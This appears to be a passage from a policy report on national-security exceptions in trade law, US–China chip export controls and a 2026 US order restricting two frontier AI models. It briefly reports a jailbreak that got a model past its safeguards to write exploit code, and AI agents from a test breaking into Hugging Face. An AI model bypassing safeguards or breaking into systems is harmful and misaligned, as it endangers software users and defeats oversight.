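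Eichensehr and Hwang looked at the consequences for companies and courts. CFIUS keeps its reasoning secret, so a buyer cannot easily predict which deals it will stop. American judges have traditionally deferred to the president on national security, and could extend this deference to the new economic claims. But Eichensehr and Hwang found early signs that judges might defer less, either in general or only when the concern is mainly economic. They did not take a strong position on whether the wider reviews are good, but they quoted the legal scholar Harlan Cohen's warning that national security could become "synonymous with national advantage". If that happened, a government could cite security to justify any measure that made its country richer than a rival.

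### The security exception in trade law

International trade law has a clause on this very problem. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, allows a state to break the treaty's other rules for the sake of its "essential security interests". Paragraph (a) lets it withhold sensitive information, and paragraph (c) lets it carry out its duties under the UN Charter, such as a Security Council embargo. Paragraph (b) is the one that governments argue about. It permits action that a state "considers necessary" to protect those interests in three circumstances:

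- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that "directly or indirectly" supply a military establishment.
- The state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The disagreement is over how much the word "considers" covers. If it covers the whole paragraph, each state decides for itself whether there is an emergency, and lawyers call such a clause self-judging.

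The American officials who drafted the clause in 1947 argued about this among themselves. Some wanted complete freedom for the United States. Others feared that every country would then use security as an excuse, and one said it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter", the wider trade charter they were negotiating. The second group won the delegation's vote.

No panel of WTO judges ruled on the clause for more than seventy years. The first to do so heard a complaint from Ukraine. From 2016 Russia had made Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan take a detour through Belarus, and it banned some goods from making the journey at all. The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), divides the decisions between the panel and the state:

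| Question | Who decides | Answer in Russia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel | Yes, since 2014 |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Yes |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | The state, in good faith | The security of the border with Ukraine |
| Could the measures plausibly protect them? | The panel, with a lenient test | Yes |
| Were the measures necessary? | The state | Not for the panel to judge |

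The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they also raise concerns about defence or public order. The further a situation is from war, the more precisely the state has to explain its security interests. A state cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest.

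Russia won, although the panel called its explanation only "minimally satisfactory". That was enough because the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict. Russia did not have to show that sending lorries through Belarus made anyone safer. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis in the World Trade Review, called the panel's plausibility check circular and its economic scrutiny too weak, but still found a legal case for the result.

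China took part in the case as a third party. Like several other governments, including the United States, it thought states should have wide discretion to identify their own essential security interests. It is hard to hold that position and also complain generally that other states define security too broadly, though China could still object when a state uses security as a pretext.

### The steel cases and the American reply

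The United States lost the next major test. In 2018 President Trump used Section 232 to put tariffs of 25% on imported steel and 10% on aluminium. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs at the WTO. In China's case, the panel found that the tariffs exceeded American commitments and that exemptions for countries such as Australia and Brazil broke the rule on equal treatment (WTO, 2022). The United States could therefore win only under Article XXI.

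In USTR's *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* (2019), a submission from the Office of the US Trade Representative, American lawyers mainly argued that the panel could do no more than note that the United States had invoked the clause. Later they also argued that there was in fact an emergency, according to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023). They pointed to the world's excess capacity to make steel, as *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) recounts.

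The panel in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* was not persuaded. According to a Japanese commentary by Kobayashi, it held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its gravity. This sounds stricter than the "heightened tension" in the 2019 ruling, and the panel did not expressly rely on that ruling, so it is unclear which standard a future panel would apply.

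USTR (2022) rejected the rulings on the day they came out. It said the United States had held for over 70 years that WTO panels could not review national security. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, called this "at best, a self-serving reinterpretation of history", and the 1947 vote supports him. In January 2023 the United States announced it would appeal. An appeal kept the rulings from taking legal effect, because the WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Washington had blocked new appointments to it.

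A serious argument for the American position is that trade judges in Geneva do not see secret intelligence and will not have to answer to the public if they forbid a precaution and an attack follows. But if every state is the only judge of its own security, the United States has no legal objection when China uses the same clause against American companies.

### An imagined ban on AI chips

Suppose a country that makes advanced AI chips bans all chip sales to a rival, and the rival complains to the WTO. The GATT generally forbids export bans and requires equal treatment of all members. The exporter has broken both rules, so it needs Article XXI, the security exception, to excuse the ban.

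The clause on nuclear materials does not apply, because a chip is not a nuclear material. The clause on the UN Charter applies only if the Security Council has ordered an embargo on the rival.

The clause on military supply is more promising. It should cover chips for the rival's army, and the word "indirectly" probably extends it to a company that writes the army's targeting software. But the 2019 panel took "relating to" to require a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means", and it is hard to see how banning sales to a hospital chain has that relationship to supplying an army. The exporter could reply that the hospitals might pass on their chips or rent out computing time. The strength of that reply depends on how often buyers do this and whether inspectors would notice.

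To defend the whole ban, the exporter will probably need an emergency, and a race to build better AI is not one. Both panels would probably have accepted a naval blockade of a neighbour by the rival as an emergency. A long period of military tension without fighting is a harder case. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog, took the view that the United States was already in an emergency of the "heightened tension" kind, though its writer thought this might be a minority opinion. The exporter would have more trouble showing that such tension was an emergency under the 2022 standard.

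Even if there is an emergency, the exporter has to name the interest it is protecting. "Keeping our lead in AI" would look like a relabelled commercial interest. "Stopping the rival's navy from training software to find our submarines" is specific, and a chip ban is a plausible way to do that. The panel's review would then end, because the exporter alone judges whether the ban is necessary. The panel could not strike down the ban even if licences for civilian buyers would work just as well. A ban can therefore be lawful under Article XXI even if it goes much further than the danger requires.

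The GATT covers goods, so it would not settle a dispute over renting the same chips through a cloud provider. That dispute would fall under a separate treaty on services, which has its own security exception.

### China's complaint against the United States

On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, China began a WTO dispute (DS615) over American controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The case has hardly moved since. Kanth (2022), in *Trade: China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, reported that China accused the United States of "over-generalizing" national security, a literal translation of 泛化, the verb Xi used in 2026. China claims that the controls break WTO rules on equal treatment, export restrictions, and the fair publication and administration of trade rules. It also cites the WTO's agreements on services, investment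 measures and intellectual property.

A WTO dispute begins with consultations between the two governments and goes to a panel only if the consultations fail and the complainant requests one. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending. Its last entries, from February 2023, are US replies to Taiwan and Russia, which had asked to join the consultations. Taiwan had pointed out that its industry earned 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue. In its reply, USTR repeated that national security was not open to WTO review.

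China does not appear to have asked for a panel since. Perhaps its lawyers saw little point in winning a ruling that the United States could block with an appeal. They may also have worried about losing, or about a precedent that other countries could use against China's own export controls.

### Telling a security measure from an economic one

Article XXI lets a state decide for itself which measures are necessary for its security, so anyone judging whether a measure is really about security needs stricter tests. The table applies five such tests to measures that predate the current dispute over AI.

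| Test | China's 2014 ownership rule for bank firewalls | US steel tariffs, 2018 | US order to sell Grindr, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named threat: who might do what harm? | Foreign suppliers might spy on banks or cut them off | Imports might ruin an industry that the military needs | China might obtain private data on American officials |
| Causal link: would the measure reduce that harm? | Partly; local ownership helps against a cut-off but not against bad code | Weakly | Yes, if the owner could reach the data |
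| Fit: does it cover the dangerous cases and spare the rest? | Badly; it excluded safe foreign products and admitted weak Chinese ones | Badly; it also hit steel from close allies | Well; the app kept running under a new owner |
| Consistency: does it treat similar dangers alike? | No; all foreign suppliers failed, whatever their home country's laws | Doubtful; some countries won exemptions | Doubtful; data brokers could still sell similar data abroad |
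| Review: can an outsider check it? | No independent review; regulators suspended the guide after protests | A WTO panel did, and the United States rejected its ruling | Hardly; CFIUS does not explain its decisions |

The causal link between the steel tariffs and national security was weak because the American military needed so little steel. Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, wrote in 2018 that it needed about 3% of domestic production. A link can also be hard to prove even when it isn't weak. If a government fears a weapon that does not exist yet, it can only explain how the restricted product would help someone build that weapon, and say what evidence would change its mind.

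A government can consistently restrict chip sales to enemies but not to friends, because the danger of a chip depends partly on who has it. A restriction that the government will lift for money is harder to defend. Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, report that the Trump administration made chip companies pay it a percentage of their earnings from sales to China in exchange for export licences. Payment does not make the chips safer in Chinese hands, and if they were already harmless there, the companies should not have needed to pay. Eichensehr and Deeks argue that the profit motive distorts security decisions and creates conflicts of interest.

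A measure can pass all the tests even if the officials behind it also wanted to help domestic industry. Motives are usually mixed, and outsiders can seldom tell which came first. The H20 inquiry pleased Chinese chipmakers, for example, but that would not have made a hidden off switch in the chip any less dangerous.

Governments resist review more than any other test, partly for good reason, since a full explanation might reveal what their spies know. But the review need not be public or conducted by a foreign judge. Heath suggests several arrangements between complete trust in governments and litigation in Geneva. Governments could strengthen their own administrative procedures, discuss disputed measures in a political forum, or keep a measure but bear some of the cost it imposes on other countries. Under the last arrangement, a state that banned chip exports might have to accept higher tariffs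 on its other goods. It would not have to disclose intelligence, but it would have a reason not to claim a threat it did not believe in.

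## The charge of overstretching, tested on chip export controls

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries' data centres. The next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of repeatedly overstretching national security, interfering with normal trade between China and other countries, and suppressing China's high-tech industries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that Washington had "generalized the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

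### The argument in premises

Chinese officials usually make this charge in a sentence or two and don't set out the reasoning behind it. Their statements suggest an argument like this:

1. National security justifies trade restrictions only against military threats.
2. AI chips serve mostly civilian purposes.
3. The American controls hit civilian companies.
4. The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead in AI.
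5. The controls therefore overstretch national security.

The complaint about civilian companies comes up most often. After new American guidance in spring 2026, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the United States had severely harmed the legitimate interests of Chinese companies in the name of national security (Beijing Review, 2026).

The complaint about civilian companies amounts to a charge that the controls go too far, and the one about staying ahead amounts to a charge that national security is a pretext. Either charge could be true without the other.

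The reasoning also has a gap, because showing that most uses of a product are peaceful doesn't settle whether a state may control it. Most buyers of ammonium nitrate are farmers, but governments still restrict its sale because it can be used to make bombs. The answer also depends on how much damage the harmful uses could do and whether officials can tell a dangerous buyer from a harmless one.

### The American answers

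The claim that national security covers only military threats conflicts with China's own National Security Law. It is also too narrow, since criminals who use AI to shut down a country's hospitals threaten its security. Chinese officials would do better to argue that a restriction must address a serious and specific danger, a standard many American officials would accept.

American officials can accept that most AI chips do civilian work and still defend export controls, because a chip used to recommend videos can also be used to help a general choose targets. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA sought drone swarms, algorithms to target satellites, underwater sensor networks that might track American submarines,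 and software to help commanders make decisions. It also sought American-designed chips, probably through third-party distributors.

The documents are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weaker evidence of what it has. Many of the requests were for small sums and short projects, which suggests they were experiments. Bresnick concedes that several military uses, particularly recognising objects in images, may not need advanced chips. Even a perfect embargo would therefore leave much of China's military AI intact.

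The United States justifies restricting civilian companies by arguing that they supply the military. DeepSeek trains its models on American hardware, and its name appears repeatedly in the PLA documents. The Pentagon lists Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies. An army that can use a civilian company's model doesn't need to buy the chips that trained it, so a ban on sales to the army alone would achieve little. But the PLA can also download an open-weight model from an American developer. Refusing chips to DeepSeek helps only to the extent that its models are better for military work than those anyone can already get.

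Controls also work only if the buyer can't get the product elsewhere. The American case is strong on this point, at least for now. Bresnick reports that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors would produce. Chinese factories still depend on foreign firms for the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

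American officials have openly stated the aim that China accuses them of having. The introduction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". Their best defence is that a technological lead can itself provide security. If American developers are six months ahead of a rival in building a model that can find flaws in banking software, banks have six months to fix those flaws. Bresnick similarly calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time to prepare.

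That defence depends on what the government does with the time. A six-month lead doesn't protect a bank that never updates its software. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, since any Chinese progress, even in designing batteries, would reduce the lead and so justify another restriction. Officials who rely on this argument need to explain which lead they want to keep and which attack it helps prevent. Otherwise the lead is just an economic advantage, and China's complaint is fair.

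### Security at another country's expense

Xi's second complaint, that states put their own security above that of others, draws on an older principle called indivisible security. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and most European countries recognised that security in Europe was indivisible. A charter their successors adopted in Istanbul in 1999 was more explicit, committing each state not to strengthen its security at the expense of others. Russia later cited this principle to oppose NATO's expansion. NATO governments replied that the same charter lets every state choose its own alliances. Xi made indivisible security part of his Global Security Initiative in 2022.

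The principle gives contradictory answers when applied strictly to chips. Suppose China's navy wants American chips to train software that finds submarines. Selling them would make American submarine crews less safe, while refusing would leave China's navy less able to defend its coast, so each side can say that the other is gaining security at its expense. If a measure is acceptable only when no other state feels less secure, every state can veto every other state's defences, and China would need American consent before restricting its own exports.

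A weaker version of the principle avoids the veto. A state could still protect itself, but it would have to consider the harm to other countries and choose the less harmful of two equally effective measures. This is more demanding than the security exception in trade law, which lets each state judge for itself what is necessary, but it is reasonable.

On this version, the November 2026 rule is most open to criticism for its effects on countries other than China. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. A Malaysian data centre that has never broken a rule may lose customers so that the United States can be more confident about China. American officials might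 reply that smugglers have used these countries before, which is a reason for some restriction. But Chinese officials can fairly ask whether inspecting the data centres would have worked as well.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the controls in October 2022, requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just below the limits. A year later the bureau widened the rules to cover many of these. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the bureau's reason at the time was to restrict Beijing's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The 2023 rules also required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

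In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule's controls on model weights covered only certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Meanwhile, companies were unsure which parts of the older rules still applied.

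The policy on the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip. In July it said it would grant licences, although the chip was no less powerful than it had been in April. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026) describes as six times more powerful than the other American chips allowed there. The rule that carried this out took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such applications, but now they would consider each one individually. Among other conditions:

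- Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States.
- Exports must not delay orders from American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out banned users, such as military ones.

On 31 May the bureau published guidance that Chinese companies abroad still needed licences, as they had since 2023. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that some may have bought chips without licences after the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way in about a year. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the department had already told it by letter that it needed licences. The guidance did not require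 data centres to stop using chips they already had.

Members of Congress wanted stricter controls. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. A House committee approved it in April 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry again objected to "the over-extension of the concept of national security", according to China Daily's *China warns against US export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026). By mid-November the Senate had put the MATCH Act into its version of the annual defence bill, along with proposals for Congress to review chip licences and for companies to track exported chips. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) thought the House might well accept these measures.

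Under the November rule, in effect since the 19th, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power from advanced American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 750 H200 chips. A company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among data centres that operate as one. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

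Trump and Xi did not resolve the chip dispute in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Applying the five tests

The controls have changed so often that a single verdict on all of them would be misleading. The table assesses three versions separately, using the tests for telling a security measure from an economic one.

| Test | Chip bans, 2022 and 2023 | H200 sales with a tariff, January 2026 | Limits on remote access, November 2026 |
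|---|---|---|---|
| Named threat | China's forces might gain an advantage from advanced AI | Mainly the loss of American superiority | Weapons development, cyberattacks, espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation |
| Causal link | Plausible for large models, weaker for image recognition | Weak; officials can't easily check who uses the chips in China | Plausible, if data centres identify their customers correctly |
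| Fit | Loose; a hospital needs a licence just as an army does | Poor; the cap depends on American sales | Better for harmless uses in China, worse for buyers in five other countries |
| Consistency | Fair; officials closed loopholes as they found them | Poor; officials had been refusing the same chips | Mixed; the limit is stricter abroad than in China |
| Review | Little outside the government | Little; individual licences are secret | Little beforehand; public comments until 19 January 2027 |

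The cap on H200 sales fits the danger poorly. If American companies buy twice as many H200s, China can buy twice as many too, although the danger has not changed. The cap makes more sense as a way to keep America ahead of China, because it guarantees American customers at least two chips for every one that goes to China. The bureau explained that the conditions would keep a buyer's country from exceeding America's computing capabilities.

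The November rule fits better because it exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products in online shops and posts on social media. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, these systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption addresses part of China's complaint about civilian companies and shows that officials can separate some civilian uses from military ones. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since a company could rent chips to run a shop's recommendations and also use them to train a language model.

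The licence requirement for the five other countries exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if they meet reporting rules. An American cloud provider in Jakarta can therefore buy chips more easily than an Indonesian one. The exemption has a security reason, because American officials can more easily inspect and punish an American firm. But it also gives that firm a commercial advantage, and Indonesians might reasonably suspect that officials in Washington were aware of this.

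The limits on computing abroad are hard to reconcile with the H200 policy. A Chinese company needs a licence to rent about 750 H200s in Malaysia, while the January rule would allow exporters to send China about a million if officials approved the licences. American officials can visit a data centre in Malaysia with the local police, which they could hardly do in Shanghai. If the worry is secret military use, chips in Malaysia should be less dangerous than those in China. McGuire points out in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that keeping Chinese companies from using American chips abroad protects American cloud providers from competition, but also ensures that the chips go to China for training AI and other sensitive work.

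Relations with China have also affected when the United States enforces its rules. As part of a trade truce with China, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended a new rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The rule extended export restrictions to companies owned by firms on American blacklists. A year later, officials were arguing about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to it. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that investigators had been looking into the company since 2024.

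A government can have good reasons to delay a security measure, such as avoiding a trade war that would do more damage. But if it can wait a year to improve relations, it can't also claim that the danger rules out compromise.

All three versions are weakest on review. The bureau published the November rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, although Congress has given the bureau wide freedom to use it for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas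 data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The bureau employs the engineers and licensing officers who know how exporters get around the rules, so others might make practical mistakes if they wrote the rules instead. Having Congress review licences would help a little. The AI Overwatch Act would give legislators 30 days' notice before the government could approve a sale of advanced chips to China, similar to the notice they get for arms sales. Legislators can read classified evidence, which would partly answer the objection that no outsider can check a security claim. But many of them have promised voters to be tough on China, so they would be better at catching a reckless sale than an unjustified refusal.

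### Paying for a licence

Trump said in December 2025 that 25% of the money from H200 sales to China would be "paid to" the United States. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government instead collects the money through a tariff on imports. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. Because the January rule requires testing in the United States, chips bound for China must go there first, and the importer pays 25% of their value at the border. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the tariff essentially puts Trump's promise into effect, although it also covers chips bound for other countries.

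The tariff was imposed under Section 232, the import-security law also used for the steel tariffs of 2018. Because the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups and public bodies, it applies mainly to chips that will soon be re-exported. An H200 that spends a few days in an American laboratory before going to Shanghai does no obvious harm as an import. The tariff is probably the clearest case of overstretching in American chip policy, though it affects how the government raises money more than whether China can get the chips.

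The payment also weakens the security case for the export controls, since it doesn't make any chip safer. Officials could argue that the money compensates for a moderate danger, but the sum is very small next to the American defence budget. Even if the tariff applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion in chips that Nvidia sold to China in its best-documented quarter, it would raise about $600 million.

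A better argument for the sales is that Chinese developers who keep using American chips will remain dependent on them. The payment is not part of that argument and works against its goal, because a government that wants Chinese companies to choose Nvidia over Huawei should not make Nvidia's chips more expensive.

The deal shows that the Trump administration was willing to bargain over one security restriction. Chinese officials can reasonably expect it to do so again, and they have less reason to believe the next official who says that a chip is too dangerous to sell. But the deal doesn't show that the original controls were a pretext. Different officials wrote the 2022 rules, and the government still bans sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, whatever the buyer offers.

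Critics who want stricter controls also dislike the arrangement. McGuire, who helped tighten the controls under Biden, calls the January rule "strategically incoherent" because it acknowledges serious risks while creating a way to sell the chips. He would ban all AI chip exports to China. A ban would be consistent, but it would fit the danger even less closely than the rule does, because it would also stop every harmless sale.

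### How many chips China received

The January rule allowed far more H200s than China received. McGuire estimated the cap at about one million, based on sales of two million in the United States. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered twice the estimated cap. But according to reports that Mayer Brown cites, Chinese customs officers temporarily stopped clearing the chips, and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary.

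In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licences granted, but he did not give a number. FDD, a research institute that favours tighter controls, said Beijing had by then allowed some companies to buy the chips, reportedly including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance.

Sales then rose for a few months. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from its Hopper series, which includes the H200, in the quarter it reported on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. Interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company had since stopped shipping the chips to China. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, as Betz (2026) reported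 in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. McGuire calculated that a million H200s would add 250% to the AI computing power that China could install in 2026 using only domestic chips, which implies that domestic production was equivalent to about 400,000 H200s. 80,000 chips would therefore add about 20%, which would be useful to a few companies but is far less than the January rule permitted.

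The unlicensed chips may have supplied more computing power than the licensed sales, especially if many were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Hundreds of thousands of them may have gone to Chinese companies abroad between 2025 and 2026, but that rough estimate comes from one unnamed source. Smugglers also sent chips to China itself. In December 2025 the US Justice Department arrested two men in an investigation of a Houston-based ring that allegedly shipped H200s and other advanced chips.

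### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls have almost certainly made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Bresnick notes that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in other countries' data centres, which they would have less reason to do if they had enough good chips at home. Chinese officials have reportedly told AI laboratories to run their finished models on Chinese chips while considering letting them use H200s for advanced research, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet good enough for that research.

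It is less clear how much this has delayed Chinese models. DeepSeek released a leading model in early 2025, and Moonshot announced its very large Kimi K3 in July 2026. Supporters of the controls can say that these models would have been better or come out earlier with more chips, while opponents can say that scarcity taught Chinese engineers to use chips efficiently. The release dates are consistent with both accounts, and there is no agreed estimate of how many months the controls have delayed China.

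Chinese developers could buy weaker chips legally, rent better ones abroad and obtain others from smugglers, so their progress is weak evidence of what a strict ban would have done. The limits on remote access may provide better evidence, but data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences.

Opponents also argue that the controls help China in the long run by pushing it to make its own chips. MacCarthy thinks Chinese leaders would rather accept weaker chips for a time than depend permanently on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Bresnick replies that Chinese leaders decided to reduce their dependence more than a decade ago and will keep subsidising domestic chips whatever the United States does. The 2006 State Council plan supports his claim that China already had this aim. But the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who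 would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and a company with customers can improve its products faster than one that relies on subsidies.

Selling more chips under the H200 policy did not appear to be altering China's push to build its own AI industry either, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research group. According to Bresnick, Beijing recently told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. American officials therefore probably have less influence over China's long-term plans than either side of the debate in Washington assumes. They have more influence over how much computing power Chinese companies can use in the next few years. But IST notes that officials have yet to settle what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success.

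## Restricting AI models in the name of safety

Chip controls make it harder for other countries to build AI. In June 2026 the US government went further and cut foreigners off from two finished American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared that hostile intelligence services could use them. A government could defend such an order as keeping AI under human control. If that defence is sound, Xi's demand for human control can justify some of the restrictions that fall under his complaint about overstretching national security.

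### The argument from control to restriction

The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Some AI models can do grave harm.
2. The more people can use a model, the harder it is to keep the model under human control.
3. States have a duty to keep AI under human control.
4. A state may therefore deny its most dangerous models to people in other countries.

Some models can plausibly do grave harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. But restricting a model, like restricting chips, prevents harm only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

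Whether wide access weakens control depends on how people get the model. A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud partner manages, so the developer can watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off. More users mean more attempts to get round the safeguards, but the developer can still switch the model off, however many customers it has. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model for everyone who uses it. The argument that wide access weakens control is therefore much stronger against publishing weights than against selling access, although the June order concerned two closed models.

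Limiting access also protects only against misuse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from an internal OpenAI test, so restricting customers' access would not have stopped them.

The final step, from limiting access to excluding foreigners, requires a reason to think that foreigners are more dangerous. One reason is that American police can arrest a hacker in Ohio but not one in St Petersburg. Another is that a rival's intelligence service has the motive and money to attack American power stations. These are good reasons to keep a hacking tool from a rival's spies, but they do not obviously justify denying it to a hospital in Leeds.

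### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that look for flaws in important software.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both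 models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

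*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

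Anthropic later published more specific evidence, though it had an obvious interest in the result. It reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, Chinese spies could have used a Chinese model to get everything in the Amazon report that the order denied them. The government could still have worried that a better bypass would follow, since Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

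Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says the center's researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the company improved them.

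### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. It lets officials send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once.

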